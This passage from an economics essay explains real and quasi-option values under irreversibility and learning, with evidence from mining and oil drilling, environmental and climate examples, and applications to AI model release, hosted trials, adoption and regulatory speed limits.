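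McDonald and Siegel also let the project's value drop suddenly to zero, as it might if another inventor brought out something better. This risk has the same effect as adding the yearly chance of a drop to the discount rate. If V isn't growing, a 4 per cent chance a year lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.64 times the cost. A firm that could lose its opportunity this way should therefore invest at a lower value of V, though still a higher one than the NPV rule requires.

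The cost can fluctuate too. McDonald and Siegel's example is a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida, whose cost includes the lost use of the park for recreation. The government should then base its decision on the ratio of benefits to costs. If each has a volatility of 20 per cent and they move independently, the threshold in the base case rises from 2 to about 2.6. If they tend to rise and fall together, the ratio fluctuates less and the threshold is lower.

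### Two option values and one decision

Economists have sometimes treated real option value and quasi-option value as the same thing. Anthony Fisher argued in 2000 that they were equivalent, which would have allowed environmental economists to use the results of real options theory. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that part of his argument depended on a faulty inequality and that the two values are equal only in special cases. Fisher conceded the point that year, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

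Mensink and Requate's correction is that real option value equals quasi-option value plus the "pure postponement value", which is the value of waiting without news minus the value of acting now. For the release in the previous section, the real option value is 9 + (5 − 11) = 3.

That formula is correct only when waiting is the better choice and NPV is positive. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the general relation. Real option value can't fall below zero, because a developer with the right to wait doesn't have to use it. If NPV is negative, it isn't subtracted, because a developer that had to choose between publishing now and never publishing would not publish. The table changes only the release's payoff this period.

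| Benefit this period | NPV | Quasi-option value | Value of mere postponement | Real option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −2 | 9 | 5 | 14 | Wait |
| 6 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 3 | Wait |
| 10 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 0 | Publish now |

Real option value and quasi-option value have different decision rules. A developer using real option value should wait if that value is positive. If it is zero, the developer should publish now when NPV is positive and drop the idea when NPV is negative. A developer using quasi-option value needs the test from the previous section, in which NPV must exceed the sum of quasi-option value and the value of mere postponement.

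With the widget factory, it is especially easy to overlook the value of mere postponement. NPV is $300 and quasi-option value is only about $114, but comparing the two omits the $273 that the firm could expect from building next year even without new information.

The 2015 paper expresses both ideas in financial terms. Real option value is what traders call an option's time value, the amount by which its price exceeds what the holder would get by using it immediately. Quasi-option value is the value of the less valuable of two options, a call and a put, where a put is the right to sell at a fixed price. In the release example, the right to publish after good news is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14, and the right to be rid of a harmful model after bad news is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9. The quasi-option value is the smaller figure, 9, because the developer can use the news only to avoid the mistake in the better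 of its two fixed plans, publishing or not publishing.

The paper concludes that quasi-option value is of limited use in applied work. That is right for choosing between now and later, since real option value gives the answer directly. But calculating real option value doesn't show how much of it depends on learning. In the example, if the developer learned nothing by next period, the 9 would disappear and waiting would be worth 6 less than publishing now. Anyone who recommends a delay because of expected evidence should therefore report quasi-option value separately.

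### Do investors wait as long as the theory requires?

Natural resource investments are a good test of the theory because they are hard to reverse and the resources' prices are public. Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995), in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, studied 60 decisions by 38 Canadian copper-mining firms to open a mine or expand one by more than a fifth. Most of these decisions were made between 1961 and 1980. The sample also includes up to six years before each investment, when, on their theory, the firm was holding its option, for a total of 355 observations.

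Harchaoui and Lasserre treated the copper price as the only source of uncertainty and estimated its drift and volatility at each date from the data available by then. Volatility averaged about 14 per cent. They used these estimates to calculate the mark-up over the average cost of production that the theory requires before a firm invests, which ranged from 43 to 100 per cent depending on the assumptions about risk. They then tested whether the prices at which firms actually invested moved with this mark-up. These prices would move in proportion to the mark-up if firms followed the theory exactly, and would not depend on it if firms followed the NPV rule.

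The mark-up made a significant difference in all three versions of the model, so the tests rejected the NPV rule. In two versions the data were also consistent with exact proportionality. The version that priced the option from traded assets failed that test, but one of its simplifying assumptions also failed, so the result was hard to interpret. Harchaoui and Lasserre (2001), published under the same title, used this pricing method and again found that the mines' decisions fitted the theory. Its simulations suggested that the result doesn't depend crucially on the copper price following a random walk.

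The evidence is more limited than it might appear from the 355 observations. Every mine faced the same copper price and interest rates, so the mark-up took only about twenty different values. The sample also contains only projects that went ahead, so it excludes firms that waited and never invested. In the version of the model with risk-averse firms, a 10 per cent rise in volatility raised the trigger price by only about 2 per cent.

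Oil drilling provides a test with more frequent decisions. The economist Ryan Kellogg compared drilling in Texas with the oil price volatility that traders expected, which he inferred from the prices of options on oil futures. When expected volatility rose, drillers cut back by about the amount that is optimal under the theory. A firm that ignored such changes would have lost a significant amount of money.

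In a laboratory experiment reported in *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) let people decide when to pay a fixed cost for an asset whose value fluctuated randomly. The opportunity could vanish at any moment, which has the same effect as a discount rate. Their working paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports that 69 people each played 80 rounds. People invested close to the best threshold when it was only a little above cost but too early when it was higher, although the average value at which they invested moved towards the optimum by the last 20 rounds.

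The participants responded too weakly to changes in volatility and in the risk of expiry. They seem to have learned from regret, since they reliably became more patient after investing too early. They reacted more strongly on average to missed opportunities, but those reactions varied more from person to person. This learning may help oil drillers, who make the same choice many times, but someone who faces an irreversible decision once is more like a participant in the first round than in the eightieth.

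*Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build* (Marmer and Slade, 2018) also studies copper but finds the opposite of the standard result. Marmer and Slade collected the opening dates, from 1835 to 1986, of 340 American copper mines and estimated when firms decided to go ahead and the copper price that triggered the decision. Greater uncertainty encouraged investment and lowered the trigger price for many mines.

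Their explanation is that a mine takes years to build. In the standard model, a firm can start production as soon as the price rises, so it loses little by waiting. If building takes several years, a firm that hasn't started when the price rises will miss the high prices, and the more volatile the price, the more it may miss. Firms can also limit their losses if the price has fallen by the time the mine is nearly ready. In 2013, for example, Chile's copper commission announced the postponement of several projects due to open that year. Greater uncertainty therefore makes both waiting and starting more valuable, and either effect can be larger.

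Harchaoui and Lasserre ignored construction time, so their study can't rule this out for Canada. Marmer and Slade had to use imperfect stand-ins for some variables to cover 150 years, but their account fits the pattern in the earlier studies of single projects that they review. Uncertainty clearly reduced investment in Texan drilling and in refinery expansions, which are smaller steps than a new mine. Results were mixed for new oil fields and condominiums, which take longer to build. The threshold formula is therefore most reliable for decisions that take effect quickly.

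## When irreversibility does not favour delay

Uncertainty can favour an early start in some cases, such as a mine that takes years to build. The 1974 result is also less certain to hold when people can choose how much to develop, and it can reverse when waiting also causes an irreversible loss.

The result that irreversibility favours delay holds when the choice is all or nothing, because later information is useless to someone who has already acted. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves this without assuming anything about the decision-maker's risk aversion or how one period's choice affects the next period's benefits. The result also holds when benefits are linear, since the choice then reduces to all or nothing.

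A planner who has developed half of a valley, though, can still use new information about the other half. Information then has some value whatever the planner did first, and the prospect of receiving it favours developing more land at first if it is worth more to a planner who has developed more. This is sometimes the case, although information is usually worth less to such a planner.

### Epstein's condition

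Suppose a person chooses a level x₁ now, then hears some news, and then chooses x₂. The payoff is U(x₁, x₂, z), where z is the unknown fact. After the news, the person gives each possible value zᵢ a probability ξᵢ and does as well as possible, which is worth

J(x₁, ξ) = max Σ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ),

where the maximum is over every x₂ that x₁ still allows. Let J′ be the slope of J with respect to x₁, or how much a little more x₁ is worth once the news has come. Epstein's theorem is that if J′ is a concave function of ξ, better news never raises the best x₁, and if J′ is convex, better news never lowers it. If J′ is neither, the best x₁ can move either way, depending on the probabilities and the news.

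A function is convex if its average over several points is at least its value at the average point, and concave if it is at most that. More informative news spreads out the beliefs a person might hold after hearing it, but the average of those beliefs over all the news that might come is still what the person believes today. If J′ is convex in those beliefs, the wider spread raises its average, so a little more x₁ is worth more and the person chooses more of it.

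One of Epstein's examples, a planner who can pave farmland to build highways, fits the 1974 pattern. Let x₁ be the farmland left intact. One more hectare adds value next period only if the planner then wants to keep it, because otherwise the planner can pave it. J′ is therefore the larger of zero and the expected gain from keeping the hectare. The larger of two linear functions is convex, so a planner who expects better information paves less.

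### A saver who spends more because news is coming

The opposite can happen to someone deciding how much to save. Imagine a woman with $120 to live on for two years. She must invest whatever she doesn't spend this year, and she can divide it between two ventures. One will double her money and the other will lose all of it, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Without news, she splits her savings equally and gets back exactly what she saved, so she spends $60 a year. Now suppose she will learn which venture is good after this year's spending but before she invests. Every dollar she saves will then become two.

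Her choice depends on how fast an extra dollar loses value to her as she gets richer, which economists measure by the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice as much to spend, and at 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

| Relative risk aversion | Spends this year, no news | Spends this year, news coming | Has next year, news coming |
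|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | $60 | $40 | $160 |
| 1 | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| 2 | $60 | $70 | $99 |
| Extremely high | $60 | $80 | $80 |

Spending is irreversible, since she can't invest money she has already spent when the news comes. Yet at a coefficient of 2 she spends $10 more because she expects news. If she still saved $60, she would have $120 next year instead of $60. Each saved dollar would become two, but each of those would be worth only a quarter as much to her, so saving the last dollar would do half as much good as before. In Epstein's terms, J′ is concave, where x₁ is the amount saved.

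In Epstein's own example, a saver spreads wealth over three periods and learns something about the return on later savings before making them. The prospect of this information again increases saving if the coefficient is below 1, reduces it if the coefficient is above 1, and has no effect if it equals 1.

### Prudence and precaution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar dividing line for pollution. In their model people use a good that may turn out to be toxic. They use c₁ of it in the first period and c₂ in the second, and a fraction δ of the first amount remains harmful. If x is the damage per unit, people in the second period are left with

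c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂).

Scientists report on x before people choose c₂. Should people who expect a better report use less of the good now? The question bears on the Precautionary Principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the principle is that lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

The answer depends on two properties of the function v that turns what people are left with into well-being. Write v′, v″ and v‴ for its first, second and third derivatives. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. If the damage has only two possible levels, or the risk is small, a better report reduces use of the good now if and only if

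P ≥ 2A.

A better scientific report lets people adapt later, which makes them better off on average, so they worry less about the future and use more in the first period. But their later use will also vary with the findings, and prudent people prepare for that variation by using less now. On balance, a better report reduces first-period use only if prudence is at least twice as strong as risk aversion.

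With a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c. The condition P ≥ 2A becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, so γ can be at most 1. A person with γ = 1 is indifferent between accepting and refusing an equal chance of doubling or halving their consumption. In this model, the prospect of better science justifies holding back only if people would accept that gamble. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds.

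The model also includes a limit on cleaning up, so that the stock of the substance can't fall faster than it decays. This limit favours restraint now, and when P ≥ 2A it adds to the precaution that comes from expecting better information. In one simulation, a report moves the chance of severe damage from one half to either 70 or 30 per cent. With γ = ½, people who expect such a report use 4 units in the first period instead of 10, and fewer than 2 if the limit applies. With γ = 2 and no limit, expecting the report makes them use more in the first period. The limit works against this increase, so a slightly more informative report can reduce or increase early use, depending on how informative it already was.

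When γ equals 1, learning makes no difference unless the limit matters. Many climate models used this value, and Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why learning hardly changed the best policy in those models.

### The reply from Berkeley

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the 1974 result holds much more widely than this work implies. They correctly point out that Epstein's theorem gives sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. If J′ is neither concave nor convex, the theorem doesn't determine the direction of the effect, and the prospect of news may still favour caution in a particular case. But the 1974 result still fails for people with a constant γ above 1 in the pollution model without the clean-up limit. J′ is convex there, so Epstein's theorem implies that they should use more of the good now.

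Narain and colleagues also reinterpret another of Epstein's examples. A firm orders machines now and hires workers later, after news about the price of its product. If workers can't easily replace machines, the prospect of news can lead the firm to order more machines, which looks like a larger commitment. They argue that the larger plant is the flexible choice because it lets the firm produce anything from a little to a great deal. This keeps the principle intact but changes the advice, since a firm that wants to be able to produce a wide range of output may need to make a larger irreversible investment.

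They accept two exceptions. One involves benefits that rise and fall in waves as a project's scale increases, which they regard as a curiosity. The other is Epstein's saver. In the standard model, a single number governs both a saver's dislike of risk and her dislike of uneven consumption over time. To find out what drives her choice, they simulated savers for whom the two could vary separately. The prospect of news reduced saving only when savers strongly disliked uneven consumption, whether or not they were very averse to risk. The woman with $120 illustrates this because she bears no risk. She knows she will get back either exactly her savings or exactly double.

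Narain and colleagues consider the exception special because appraisers normally just add up an investment's benefits over the years. This reasoning is fair for a dam or a copper mine, which is too small to change how rich a country is. It is less convincing for climate policy, or for any technology that might change incomes everywhere, because the people who receive the later benefits may be so much richer that each dollar means less to them. Gollier and Treich concluded in a later review that, because of such effects, the case for keeping more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis. A later version of the Berkeley paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, offers a more useful test. The 1974 result holds if new information is worth more to those who have kept more flexibility.

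### When both choices close doors

Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as in the lake example that Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. If an authority builds a treatment plant and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it doesn't build one, another species may replace the lake trout, and the trout may never return even when the water is almost as clean as before. Quasi-option value then favours building the plant now.

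The correction for ignoring future news is the value of that news after acting minus its value after not acting. In the release example, it is 0 − 9 = −9, which favours waiting. In the lake example, it is positive, which favours acting. When acting and not acting each rule out some later options, the correction can have either sign.

Climate policy is the best-known case of this. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but a country that replaces its coal plants can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Suppose that new plants cost 10 and that warming will be serious with probability p. If the country waits a period it will know, but if warming is serious, extra damage worth D will have become permanent, and the country will then build the plants anyway. Leaving interest aside, waiting saves 10 with probability 1 − p and costs D with probability p. The country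 should therefore build now if

p × D > (1 − p) × 10.

With an even chance of serious warming, it should build now if D is more than 10. If the chance is one in four, D must be more than 30. The damage that the plants would prevent under either plan does not affect the choice, just as the good outcome did not in Bernanke's principle.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the conflict between emitting less to avoid permanent damage and investing less to avoid wasted equipment. According to Gollier and colleagues, caution about emissions was not optimal in the version of the problem where a country can't reduce its emission controls later. Another 1990s study, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggests a temporary carbon tax as a compromise, finding that it may be better than a permanent one. A temporary tax commits the government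 to less if warming turns out to be mild.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so economists can't use his theorem to show that expected learning justifies cutting emissions sooner. When Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty and learning to an existing empirical model, the prospect of better information justified smaller emission cuts today for most parameter values. Their analysis left out sunk equipment, so that can't explain the result. Gollier and colleagues point instead to the accumulation of emissions. Today's emissions limit what people can do later, but they also harm people directly, and the 1974 argument covers only the first effect.

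*Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, by Saphores and Carr, models a pollutant whose stock fluctuates and a society that can pay a sunk cost once to reduce emissions. They found no simple rule when uncertainty was small, but found that society should reduce emissions at once when it was large enough. Harm in their model rises more than in proportion to the stock, so wider swings also raise the average harm. Pindyck, by contrast, had treated the cost of the pollution to society as uncertain, and found that more uncertainty justified a longer wait. All of these economists assumed irreversible pollution and the prospect of learning, but they reached different answers because they made different assumptions about what was uncertain and what else was irreversible.

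The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. In the example, waiting is worth 14 and publishing now is worth 11. Now suppose that waiting also loses something worth L for good, beyond the 6 that the example already counts. It might be a lead over a rival, or lives that the model would have saved this period. Waiting is then worth 14 − L, so publishing now is better as soon as L is more than 3. With a chance of harm q, the developer should wait only if

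q × 30 > 6 + L.

If L is 6, the chance has to be above 40 per cent, twice the 20 per cent that was enough before. But L must be a permanent and additional loss. A benefit that arrives a period late loses only a period's worth of its value, and someone who counts the 6 again as part of L will publish too soon.

### Benefits that delay would lose

Opponents of slowing down AI can use this point. If advanced AI would cure diseases or end poverty, the people who die or stay poor during a delay can't recover what they lost. Waiting is then irreversible too, so option value doesn't automatically favour it.

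The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the losses from delay are the larger ones. For example, a ten-year delay might raise the chance that AI turns out well from 50 to 52 per cent. If a good outcome lasts until some fixed date, and a year of it is worth the same whenever it comes, the delay is worthwhile when that date is more than 260 years away. But if people discount the future at 1 per cent a year, the delay reduces the value of a lasting good outcome by about 9 per cent and raises its probability by only 4 per cent in relative terms, so the delay is a mistake. Two people who agree on everything about AI can therefore disagree about the delay because they discount differently.

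Delaying an irreversible decision is valuable only if useful information is coming and somebody can act on it. This answers the broader objection that every large change is irreversible, so applying the reasoning consistently would have meant delaying the industrial revolution. Nobody in the eighteenth century was doing research that would have revealed the effects of coal and factories within a few years, and no one could have chosen a different path for the whole economy. AI developers, by contrast, can test their models, and each can decide when to publish. It is still unclear whether a given delay would produce findings that justify it.

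### Should legislators wait?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies option value to the law. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option" because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. The value of a new rule should therefore include its effect on their future flexibility. Rinehart regards the lag of law behind technology, which is usually seen as a problem, as a reason for patience, since a hurried law may get a young market wrong.

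Rinehart cites governments' existing powers in response to the objection that the risks of AI are too great to wait. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. Rinehart also argues that speculative risks are a matter for federal rather than state law, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

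The argument depends on laws being hard to undo, which the essay doesn't show. Some effects are hard to reverse, since companies can't recover what they spend on complying, and those that have adapted to a rule may lobby to keep it. But a legislature can amend a statute or give it an expiry date, and it loses little by dropping a requirement to report test results. Even a law that makes developers wait before publishing model weights leaves the main choice open, because the legislature can lift it and developers can then publish, whereas they can't withdraw weights they have already published.

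The inequality for the power plants also applies here if a bad law replaces the wasted plants and D becomes any permanent harm that happens before legislators act. Waiting is a good policy for uses of AI whose harms courts can remedy afterwards, such as a faulty hiring tool, and Rinehart's list of existing powers is a strong argument for waiting in those cases. The argument is weak for published weights, because a regulator can fine the company or recall a product but can't retrieve the copies. Detection is also of limited use once the harm is permanent, because nobody can do much about it.

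Companies that don't know which rules they will face also have a reason to postpone investments they can't undo. Rinehart notes that businesses often seek regulation to reduce their legal risk, and that this is probably why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps. If legislators wait in order to learn, some of the companies they hope to learn from may wait too.

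## Learning by waiting and learning by use

In the release example so far, the developer learns for certain by next period whether its model is harmful. In practice, a developer may hold a model back for months and learn nothing more about whether it is harmful.

Let q now be the chance that the truth comes out while the developer waits, and keep the chance of harm at 0.3. If the truth comes out, waiting is worth 14. If it doesn't, the developer publishes next period on averages alone, which is worth 5. Waiting is therefore worth

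14q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 9q.

Publishing now is worth 11, so waiting is better only when q, the chance of learning, is above 2/3. With an even chance of learning, the developer loses 1.5 on average by waiting. If it learns nothing, it loses the full 6 that the delay costs. A delay half as long would cost 3, and would be worthwhile if the chance of learning were above 1/3.

Most tests don't settle a question completely. Suppose a test exposes a harmful model with probability q and never condemns a safe one. Publishing unless the test finds harm is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 30, or 5 + 9q again. The value therefore depends on the chance that the delay would expose the model if it were harmful. If q is 2/3, a model that passes still has a one-in-eight chance of doing harm. False alarms raise the q needed to justify the delay. If the test also condemns one safe model in ten, the developer forgoes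 1.4 on average, and the test has to catch about 82 per cent of harmful models to be worth the delay.

### When only use produces the information

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman considered the case in which people can learn the consequences of development only by developing, and showed that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion then changes. If nobody can tell whether an AI model is harmful until people have its weights, q is zero and the model's developer gains nothing by delaying the release.

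Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for some development is stronger when development itself produces information, but doubted that this happens often. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where companies drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. In most cases to which economists had applied quasi-option value, however, the unknown was the environmental cost of development or the benefit of preservation. Scientists can study the medicinal properties of a wild plant without anyone clearing the land where it grows. A plan to develop the land may prompt the research, but the information still comes from the research.

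They added that much depends on how much development it takes to learn. Freeman had assumed that a planner learns nothing without development and everything from any amount of it, however small. Consider the result for a valley with the release's numbers, where benefits are proportional to the area cleared. Clearing nothing is worth 5 and clearing everything is worth 11, but clearing a single small plot is worth almost 14, because the planner then knows what to do with the rest. A planner who expected no news would clear the whole valley, so information that only development can produce may justify much less development.

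### Waiting value and testing value

Clearing a small plot would usually reveal only a little. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume that the chance of learning rises with the area cleared and that news can also arrive on its own. Their waiting value is the gain from news that arrives on its own, and their testing value is the additional gain when clearing can also produce news.

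In the valley, let q be the chance that news arrives anyway and λ the amount that clearing everything would add to it. Clearing a share d now is worth

5 + 6d + 9(1 − d)(q + λd).

The 6d term is this period's benefit. The last term is the chance of getting news multiplied by the average saving from that news, which is 9 per unit of land still uncleared.

| Chance news arrives anyway (q) | Added chance if all is cleared (λ) | Clear nothing | Clear everything | Best share to clear | Value of clearing that share |
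|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 83% | 11.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 11 | 67% | 11.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 | 11 | 44% | 11.83 |

In the middle row, waiting isn't worthwhile, so a planner who overlooked the value of testing would clear the whole valley at once. A planner who accounts for it keeps a third of the valley back until the next period. Attanasi and Montesano emphasise this result because economists had thought of learning from development as a reason to develop more. But testing can also lead to more clearing, as in the bottom row, where a planner who could only wait would clear nothing.

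They also conclude that the value of testing always rises with the chance that information arrives without it. Their formulas support this only when the planner would clear everything without a test. When waiting is already the better choice, a higher chance of free information reduces the value of a test.

### A trial that can be stopped

A cleared plot is lost even if the test goes badly. A developer can run a cheaper kind of test by offering hosted access, because it can close the service. Suppose that hosting the model this period earns 2 instead of the 6 from publication, and reveals by next period whether publishing the weights would do harm. The trial is worth

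2 + 0.7 × 20 = 16,

compared with 14 for waiting with certain news and 11 for publishing now. The developer collects some of the benefit early and still has its choice next period. If the trial has only a chance s of revealing the truth, it is worth 7 + 9s, which is better than publishing when s is above 4/9. An idle wait needed a chance of 2/3.

A hosted trial may reveal little about the risks of publishing a model's weights, because users of a hosted model can't remove its safeguards. A year without incidents among millions of users may show that the service is safe, but give little evidence of what a determined person could do with the weights. The chance s may therefore be low. The developer may learn more from its own tests with the safeguards switched off than from a much larger number of ordinary users.

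Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how many people a trial should include. In their model a larger trial is more likely to produce information, but each additional user adds less to that chance. The best size depends on Λ, the ratio of the expected later gain from being informed to the net social cost of one more user now. If only a full release is certain to produce the information, and a trial on a quarter of the population has an even chance of doing so, the best share of the population is (Λ/2)². That share is a quarter when Λ is 1 and one-sixteenth when Λ is ½.

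A developer that bears little of the harm to others, or is more optimistic than society about the risks, has a higher ratio and so tests on too many people. It may also release the product after the trial when it shouldn't. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator decide whether a product needs a limited trial and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They compare such trials with Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Their main results assume that a release can be reversed, so the results support trials of hosted models but not trials that distribute model weights.

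Companies that buy AI face a similar choice. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares deploying a system now, running a pilot, and waiting for better models. Say deployment costs 17 and earns 10 this year, and next year's models will earn either 12 or 24, with equal chances. Leaving interest aside, a firm that deploys now and can't upgrade makes 3 over the two years (10 + 10 − 17). A firm that waits deploys only if the new models will earn 24, and makes 3.5 on average. If a pilot costs 2 and raises the firm's earnings from next year's models by a quarter, the firm makes 4.5 on average.

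The pilot beats waiting because it builds skill worth 3, which is more than the pilot costs. If the firm could deploy now and capture half of next year's improvement, deployment would be worth 7 and be the best choice. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, leaves competitors out of the model. The model also has the firm itself receive the benefits and bear the costs, so the results don't show that a developer would choose the right pilot when other people bear the harm.

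### The Collingridge dilemma

Trials become harder to stop as people come to depend on them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made this problem famous in a 1980 book. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow", because companies and customers have adapted to the technology.

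Suppose customers in the example build their businesses on the hosted model, so that closing it after bad news would cost 10. The developer would have to close it three times in ten, so the trial is worth 16 − 3 = 13. This is still better than publishing now, but worse than waiting if the developer would learn the truth without a trial. If closing would cost more than about 17, even publishing now is better on average than the trial.

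Collingridge also proposed remedies, which most people who cite the dilemma neglect, as Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They include choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, keeping several technical options available, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. The developer of a hosted model could limit the number of customers and announce an end date, which would make the service easier to close but also reduce what the developer can learn from the trial.

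The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes several kinds of technology whose risks governments have managed well. Some were new but did harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, emits known pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the damage. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the dangerous failures were hard to predict, but a small number of competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. Risks have been harder to manage when the harm occurs in newly discovered ways, depends on how people respond, or comes from broad, poorly defined capabilities.

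General-purpose AI seems to have all three of the difficult features, although hosted access at least keeps a model with one operator. The article also warns that regulators often acted only after a harmful activity had grown, as with car exhaust. Acting late worked there because the environment recovered, but it would not have if the damage had been sudden or permanent.

### Learning from adoption

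If people can discover AI's harms only by using it, there is a case for adopting it sooner. Gans (2025) makes this case in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replying to work such as Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), in which society learns about harms as time passes.

In the model Gans uses, a planner chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b each period. With probability μ, AI also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm becomes visible in the first period equals the share of people who have adopted it. If no harm appears in the first period, the planner therefore becomes more confident that AI is safe, and more so if adoption was wide.

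If the planner can reverse adoption, adopting fully now is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight on next period's results. The last term is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. Full adoption is best when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its payoff formula.) The table uses a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9, and shows the best share to adopt in the first period.

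| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reversible adoption is worth trying at a 35 per cent chance of harm, even though its expected result in the first period is a loss. When adoption is permanent, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and leads a slightly pessimistic one to try some adoption. If researchers could learn as much in a laboratory, there would be no reason to adopt early to learn.

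Gans argues that laboratory tests can identify direct effects but not what happens when many people change their behaviour. A test might show that AI makes students' essays harder to mark but miss new ways of teaching that develop later. In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) favours small experiments, run while any damage can still be limited, over a pause.

The argument is strong for hosted models and for software that companies can stop using. It fails for published weights, because a developer can't publish them to only 45 per cent of the world. If the only choices are everyone or no one, and adoption is permanent, publication reveals any harm only after the planner has nothing left to decide. The best policy is then the same as in the column without learning.

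### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In Gans's model a planner controls how fast AI spreads, but in reality companies make most of these decisions and usually know more than regulators. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied a firm that learns privately as it develops a technology and is more willing than society to take risks. They warn of "weak optimism". Suppose a technology will bring a benefit of 20 if it is safe and cost society 30 if it isn't, but the firm bears only 10 of that cost. Society should go ahead if the chance of harm is below 40 per cent, but the firm will go ahead if it is below 67 per cent.

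Suppose the chance that a technology is harmful is 60 per cent, and a harmful technology has a one in ten chance of causing visible harm in any given quarter. After four quarters without visible harm, the firm's estimate falls to about 50 per cent. The firm has become steadily more confident, although at every point society would have wanted it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a hard limit on how far the firm can go, with no additional charge for development below that limit.

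That model includes only learning by use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. Information may arrive as time passes or when the firm raises the technology's level, which is how far the firm has developed or deployed it. The level can never fall, so raising it risks making a dangerous technology permanent, but waiting delays the benefits.

A high level of use reached early and a low level maintained for years may reveal different things, so neither is always more informative. Some facts depend on both scale and time, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for a long time. Later evidence can also change the meaning of earlier results. The model allows for all of this, whereas much of the mathematics of learning in two dimensions assumes that the two sources of information are independent.

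They propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly it would raise the level if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows, and sets a cap that follows that plan. The firm can choose any level up to the cap. The regulator decides how far to raise the cap as evidence arrives from use or the passage of time.

For the release, the cap might allow only hosted access this period, and publication next period if the news is good. A firm that bore only a third of the harm would value publishing now at 6 + 14 − 3 = 17 and hosting at 16, so without the cap it would publish. With the cap it hosts, and society gets 16 instead of 11.

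The first theorem is that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies and bans gives society a better result in the worst case. The worst case covers anything the firm might know that the regulator doesn't, and however much more risk the firm is willing to take than society. If the firm knows nothing extra, no scheme can do better than the regulator running the technology itself, so no scheme can guarantee more than that. If the firm does know more, it may choose to stay below the cap. In the numerical example it would do so only if it thought the chance of harm was above 67 per cent, and society would want to stop at a much lower chance. The proof also covers a firm that holds back now to decide later. Because the firm is more willing than society to take risks, a delay that is good for the firm is also good for society.

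A regulator might announce a tax and later want to change it, because the firm has acted to influence the rules or because the regulator has ruled out some of its earlier fears. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem, which requires a finite number of technology levels, shows that among the schemes with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a clear reason to replace. It therefore works even if the regulator can't commit to it in advance.

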